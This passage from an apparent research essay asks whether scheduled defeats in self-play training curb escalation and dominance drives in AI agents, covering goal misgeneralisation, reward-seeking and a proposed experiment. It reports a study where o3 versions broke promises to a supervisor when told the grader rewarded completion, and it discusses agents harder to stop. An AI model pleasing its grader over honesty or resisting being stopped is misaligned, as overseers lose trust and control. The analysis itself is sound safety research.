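An agent that loses 70% of its matches expects less reward than one that loses 10%, so each win raises its estimate seven times as much. Over 100 matches, its 30 wins add up to more upward correction than the other agent's 90. Losing more often therefore increases how much the agent learns from each win, although the reward for winning is +1 in every row.

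These figures treat a whole match as one decision. In a long game, errors arise throughout the match, and rules such as AlphaStar's upgoing update affect how far back each error influences the learning of earlier moves.

The size of the errors does not determine whether the agent will fight less. Suppose it escalates with probability *p* and otherwise yields, and that escalating earns *E* on average and yielding earns *Y*. Under the policy update in Leimar's models, the preference for escalating changes by *α*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *V*) after the agent escalates and by −*α* *p*(*r* − *V*) after it yields. Weighting each by how often it happens gives an average change of

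*α*[*p*(1 − *p*)(*E* − *V*) − (1 − *p*)*p*(*Y* − *V*)] = *α* *p*(1 − *p*)(*E* − *Y*).

The value *V* cancels out, so the average change in the agent's willingness to fight depends on whether fighting earns more than yielding, however far the losses have lowered its expectations. A single defeat can still have a large effect, especially at a high learning rate, but over many small steps the average change determines the outcome.

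If surrender counts as defeat, *Y* is −1 and *E* is 2*w* − 1, so *E* − *Y* is 2*w*. This is positive even for an agent that wins only 10% of its fights, so losses would never train it to yield. In the earlier contest, where the prize is worth 4 points and an injury subtracts 10, yielding earns 0 and fighting an opponent that fights back earns 14*w* − 10. An agent with the same 10% win rate loses an average of 8.6 points per fight in that contest, so training discourages fighting.

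### Losses as a remedy for needless escalation

The best argument for engineered defeats is that stronger opponents punish a learned habit of escalation, and that the agent applies what it learns from them to strangers. Leimar and Bshary come closest to holding this view, although they write about animals. In their simulations, losers won fewer contests against equally strong strangers.

Some evidence also suggests that animals revise their estimates as they fight. *A normative theory of social conflict* (2023) compared models of how mice behave in conflicts. A model in which the mice updated their beliefs about each other's strength explained their actions better than models with fixed beliefs, even when those beliefs were fixed at the values the updating model had reached by the end. This fits the idea that losers yield because they think they are weak.

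Research on goal misgeneralisation explains more precisely how an artificial agent might acquire a habit of escalation and how defeats might remove it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, because the right and wrong goals led to the same behaviour in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated mouse that earned a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so the mouse could do well by going there and ignoring the cheese.

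When training levels were drawn at random, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was away from its usual place in about 10% of the levels generated. Adversaries that selected levels with high regret lowered the required share of generated levels to 1%, because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else. The strongest adversary could edit levels and knew the best possible score on each. It largely prevented the error in all three environments, even when only one in 100,000 randomly drawn levels could expose it.

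"Beat the opponent" could be a wrong goal of the same kind. In the contest over the prize, an agent that always fights loses 3 points whenever it meets an equal that is certain to fight back. If such contests make up 1% of training, the habit loses the agent an average of 0.03 points per contest, so little that training could easily fail to correct it. The earlier arithmetic implies that an adversary that maximises regret would choose these contests, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not study contests between agents.

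The remedy depends on a reward that favours the right goal in the rare cases, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. It therefore can't work where surrender scores the same as defeat. Poor estimates of regret are another obstacle, as they were for PLR. In an environment with keys and chests, training against one adversary that relied on the agent's best past scores worked less well than training on random levels, apparently because the agent rarely scored highly by chance on the informative levels.

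Even with a suitable reward, the agent may learn to yield only to the opponents that beat it, as the Chicken Coop calculation showed. The case for engineered defeats is therefore strongest when the agent has a real option to yield, meets many different opponents and can't memorise which ones to avoid.

### Losses that only make an agent harder to beat

League designers usually make the more modest claim that exploiters improve robustness. As part of their evidence for AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues report which mixture of league members was hardest to exploit at each point in training. Earlier players had little weight in these mixtures, which the researchers took as a sign that the league was not cycling through the same strategies or getting worse.

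The learning rule makes this claim plausible. If an exploiter wins with an early attack, the update makes the losing agent more likely to take actions that would have led to a better result, such as building defences sooner. A reward for winning never favours restraint, so the agent's readiness to fight may stay the same.

In mice and in Chicken Coop, the effect of losing seems to have spread beyond the opponents that caused it, but the losers could also avoid further harm by giving way. In a game without that option, agents would more likely carry over a better defence to other opponents than a tendency to yield. League designers have not tested their agents in contests that reward yielding, so we don't know whether any general change accompanies the gain in robustness.

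If losses improve only an agent's robustness, they could make a dominance drive more dangerous. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning that making an agent more capable in new situations without correcting its goal could lead to worse outcomes, because the agent becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, an agent that already fights when it should yield would be harder to stop after a month of training against exploiters.

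### Losses that select for a stronger will to win

Defeat might also have the opposite of the intended effect. When losing removes an agent from a population, the survivors have whatever motives led to winning. The closest examples are the biased learners that McNamara and colleagues modelled and the Capture the Flag population, whose reward for tagging opponents grew. Neither group of researchers claims that a league like AlphaStar's produces a will to win.

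The league lacks the mechanism, because its agents share one fixed reward for winning and a main agent keeps its network after a loss. A will to win would have to develop inside the network during ordinary training. After frequent losses, a win produces a larger prediction error, which more strongly reinforces whatever the agent did before winning. That may have been careful scouting or a timely retreat, so the larger error does not show that a will to win is developing.

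Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes a general version of this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and that a trained agent doesn't necessarily want the reward. If someone rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens the computations that led it to recognise rubbish and pick it up. None of the robot's computations were about the reward, so there are no such computations to strengthen.

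Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek it, just as evolution selected animals for reproductive success without making that their main aim. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red objects.

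In StarCraft, winning accompanies a strong economy, accurate scouting and well-timed attacks, so we can't tell from a high win rate which of these the agent's network treats as a goal. Turner's argument shows only that training to win is not sufficient evidence of a will to win, and an agent could still acquire one. He also limited the essay to methods that adjust the policy directly without a model of the environment. A network trained this way might still learn to plan internally, and its plans could aim at winning.

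The argument is even weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

### What a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such thoughts affect behaviour. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's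 documents claimed the reverse.

Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding tests, the model also increasingly favoured the grader's supposed preferences over those of users and developers, although the trend varied between tests. Further reinforcement learning evidently made this model's behaviour depend more on what it believed would earn a high score.

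This result doesn't directly contradict Turner. He defines a reward optimiser as one that reliably prefers getting a reward without completing the task to completing the task without a reward, and the o3 test didn't offer that choice. Højmark and colleagues also use a broader definition, which includes a model that pleases its grader to serve some other aim. But the experiment makes it harder to assume that a trained model ignores reward.

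It also suggests that if a language model pays attention to what its judge rewards, it might learn about the judge from a lost debate, as well as about its own arguments. More losses could then make the model better at pleasing that judge without changing its confidence or its wish to win. No experiment described here has tested this in a contest.

### Learned dominance and built-in dominance

The word "reward" can mean a training signal or something an agent wants, and theories of motivation often require it to be both. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes these as opposing demands. To serve as a training signal, reward should be simple enough to correspond to innate signals in the brain, but to be a source of value, it should be something the agent tries to achieve.

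The distinction matters for dominance because an agent might dominate others as a means of getting something else or because its reward function rewards dominance itself. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of "brain-like AGI" (hypothetical general AI that would learn from built-in drives somewhat as people do), discusses both possibilities for humans in *Social status part 2/2*. He writes that people might want to lead in an interaction because the leader gets more of what they already wanted, or because of a possible innate drive to lead.

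Two friends choosing a restaurant show the difference. If one insists on deciding only because she wants noodles, she has no reason to keep insisting once the other suggests a noodle bar. But if she has an innate drive to lead, she may still want to make the decision.

A built-in drive can be added to the earlier contest as a bonus *b* for every fight. Against an opponent that fights back, the agent then gains from fighting, by its own rewards, when

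4*w* − 10(1 − *w*) + *b* > 0, or *w* > (10 − *b*)/14.

Without a bonus, the agent fights only if it puts its chance of winning above 71%. A bonus of 3 lowers that threshold to 50%, so an agent that correctly puts its chances at 60% will fight, although it loses an average of 1.6 points from the contest itself. Defeats can correct an agent's estimate, but they don't change the bonus. To remove this incentive, the designer would have to take the bonus out of the reward function or add an equal penalty.

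A learned habit has no such number to change, but further learning can reverse it if yielding starts to be rewarded. McNamara and colleagues modelled a similar difference between two inherited biases. In their model, a bias in how an animal values rewards lasts for life, whereas the other bias only makes the animal more likely to choose a certain action at the start, after which it learns from the results.

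An agent's starting preference can last if others adapt to it. In one simulated game, animals either search for food or scrounge from those that find it. Animals that began with a strong preference for scrounging pushed the others towards searching. This made scrounging more rewarding, so the scroungers usually continued. An aggressive habit that lasted for the same reason would look much like a built-in drive to an outside observer.

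Byrnes has since revised his account of status. In a June 2026 note on *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he says that little of the post is still worth reading and recommends his newer work on "sympathy reward" and "approval reward", where he links approval reward to status-seeking. If a reward for approval can produce status-seeking, an AI trained to win people's approval might learn to seek status even if nobody rewarded dominance. Removing an explicit bonus for aggression would then not be enough to prevent this.

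### When the scheduled losses stop

A winner effect requires something to carry the result of one contest into the next. If a designer freezes an agent's network after training, a win can't change its weights. AlphaStar's policy received observations only from the current match, so winning one match could not make the frozen versions that played on Battle.net bolder in the next. They could still have learned to escalate during training, but that habit would have been equally strong after a win and after a loss.

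An agent with memory can change without further training. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* saw a record of earlier hands, and language models can refer back to anything earlier in a conversation. A string of wins in that record might lead the agent to estimate its chances differently or raise its demands, but deleting the record would remove the effect because the agent's weights have not changed.

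When the weights themselves continue to change, the end of the scheduled losses matters more. Suppose an agent has settled at a 30% win rate, so its value is −0.4, and then meets opponents it beats 90% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.01, its average value after *n* more matches is

0.8 − 1.2 × 0.99^*n*.

This corresponds to an estimated chance of winning of 68% after 100 matches and 87% after 300. The 87% estimate is correct for these opponents, but it would be 37 percentage points too high for an equally skilled opponent if the agent couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The first win after the change produces an error of +1.4, compared with +0.2 once the agent has adjusted. A period of hard losses followed by easy wins could therefore quickly strengthen whatever the agent does in those wins, which may include making threats if the new opponents give way to them.

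*Straub tail, the deprivation effect and addiction to aggression* (2006) reports that mice that had won 10 to 20 fights in a row behaved aggressively even towards a much heavier and stronger male. The paper attributes this to winning being rewarding in itself, which may lead to something like addiction. Overconfidence could also explain the behaviour, since the paper's description of the attacks doesn't cover how the mice judged their chances.

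Scheduled losses are therefore unlikely to permanently protect an agent that keeps learning. A designer could continue to mix in strong opponents, as leagues do during training, or freeze the agent and limit its memory.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A test needs a contest in which yielding is sometimes the agent's better choice and skill decides the fights. It could keep the prize of 4 and the injury penalty of 10, and have two agents choose at the same time whether to escalate. If only one escalates, it takes the prize. If both do, they play a short game of skill, and the loser takes the penalty. An agent that yields always earns 0.

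Suppose every opponent escalates half the time. An agent with a chance *w* of winning a fight then earns on average

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (14*w* − 10) = 7*w* − 3

by escalating, so escalation pays when *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%. It costs 0.9 points against a stronger opponent that the agent beats 30% of the time, and earns 0.5 against an equal and 3.3 against a weak opponent that it beats 90% of the time.

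The researchers would first train an agent mostly against weak opponents until it escalates in nearly every contest. They would then make copies and continue training them in four ways, with the same number of fights for each:

| Group | Opponents | How a fight ends | Reward for an accurate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added losses | Equals | The better play wins | No |
| Fair losses | Stronger, so the agent wins about 30% | The better play wins | No |
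| Rigged losses | Equals | The program turns 40% of the agent's wins into losses | No |
| Calibration | Equals | The better play wins | Yes |

Fair and rigged losses produce the same win rate, since 60% of 50% is 30%. But in a rigged loss, as in the T-shaped mazes that Beukman and colleagues describe, the agent has no better way to play. Only fair losses can teach it to play better or to recognise a strong opponent. Rigged losses would teach it that equally skilled opponents are dangerous, which is false outside the experiment. The calibration group would show whether a reward that scores confidence has as much effect by itself as losing.

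Each group would have two versions. In both, the agent sees a short recording of the opponent's play before it chooses, so it has some basis for judging the opponent's strength. In one version, it also sees a code that identifies the opponent. The codes should be long enough that a stranger can have one no earlier opponent used. Chicken Coop had only six numbers, which was too few for this.

After training, the researchers would freeze the agents and find new opponents to suit each one's skill, since some groups will have become more skilful than others. They could have each agent face many candidates and select those it beats 30%, 50% and 90% of the time. All agents would then have the same chances of winning in the test, whatever their skill.

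Before each contest, the researchers would record the agent's estimate of its chances and then its choice. A language model can state the estimate. For other agents, the value of escalating, *V*, gives it as (*V* + 3)/7, provided the agent has learned how often opponents fight back. A comparison with the group that had no added losses would help to separate the explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
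|---|---|
| More accurate estimates, and fewer fights only against stronger strangers | The losses improved the agent's judgement |
| Estimates that are too low, and fewer fights even against equals and weak strangers | The losses made the agent timid in general |
| Better play, but just as many fights against stronger strangers | The losses improved only robustness |
| Accurate estimates, but more fights against stronger strangers | The losses strengthened a habit or aim that doesn't depend on the chance of winning |

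Next, every agent would win 100 contests against weak opponents. Half the copies would keep learning during these wins and half would remain frozen. Both groups would then repeat the test, with and without a memory of the results. If only the learning copies became more aggressive, the change would be in their weights. A change in frozen copies that remember their wins would instead suggest that memory was responsible.

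To separate the effect of these wins from that of skill, the researchers would have to assign the wins, as in the animal experiments. Studies of people also have to separate the two. *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025) models a separate effect for each player. Without it, a strong player's usual success could look like the result of an earlier win. Many of these effects were negative for players rated 1,700 to 1,900, while some grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, had strongly positive ones.

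Researchers could also distinguish a learned habit from a built-in reward by setting the prize to zero and letting the agents keep learning. Fighting could then only lose points, so a habit should fade, but an agent with a large enough bonus for fighting would continue. With language models, they could also use the method of Højmark and colleagues to teach one copy that the judge rewards winning and another that it rewards settling. If both copies escalated equally often, their escalation would probably not depend on the score they expected.

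No published experiment appears to have both asked agents for their estimates and compared fair losses with rigged ones. Fan and colleagues studied mice, which can't report estimates, and Leimar and Bshary didn't compare the two kinds of loss.

Chicken Coop is probably the closest experiment with neural networks, because it combines hidden identities with payoffs that can favour yielding. Rachum and colleagues have released it as open-source software, so other researchers could build on it. They would need to add a game of skill, because two agents that both play hawk each lose 10 points.
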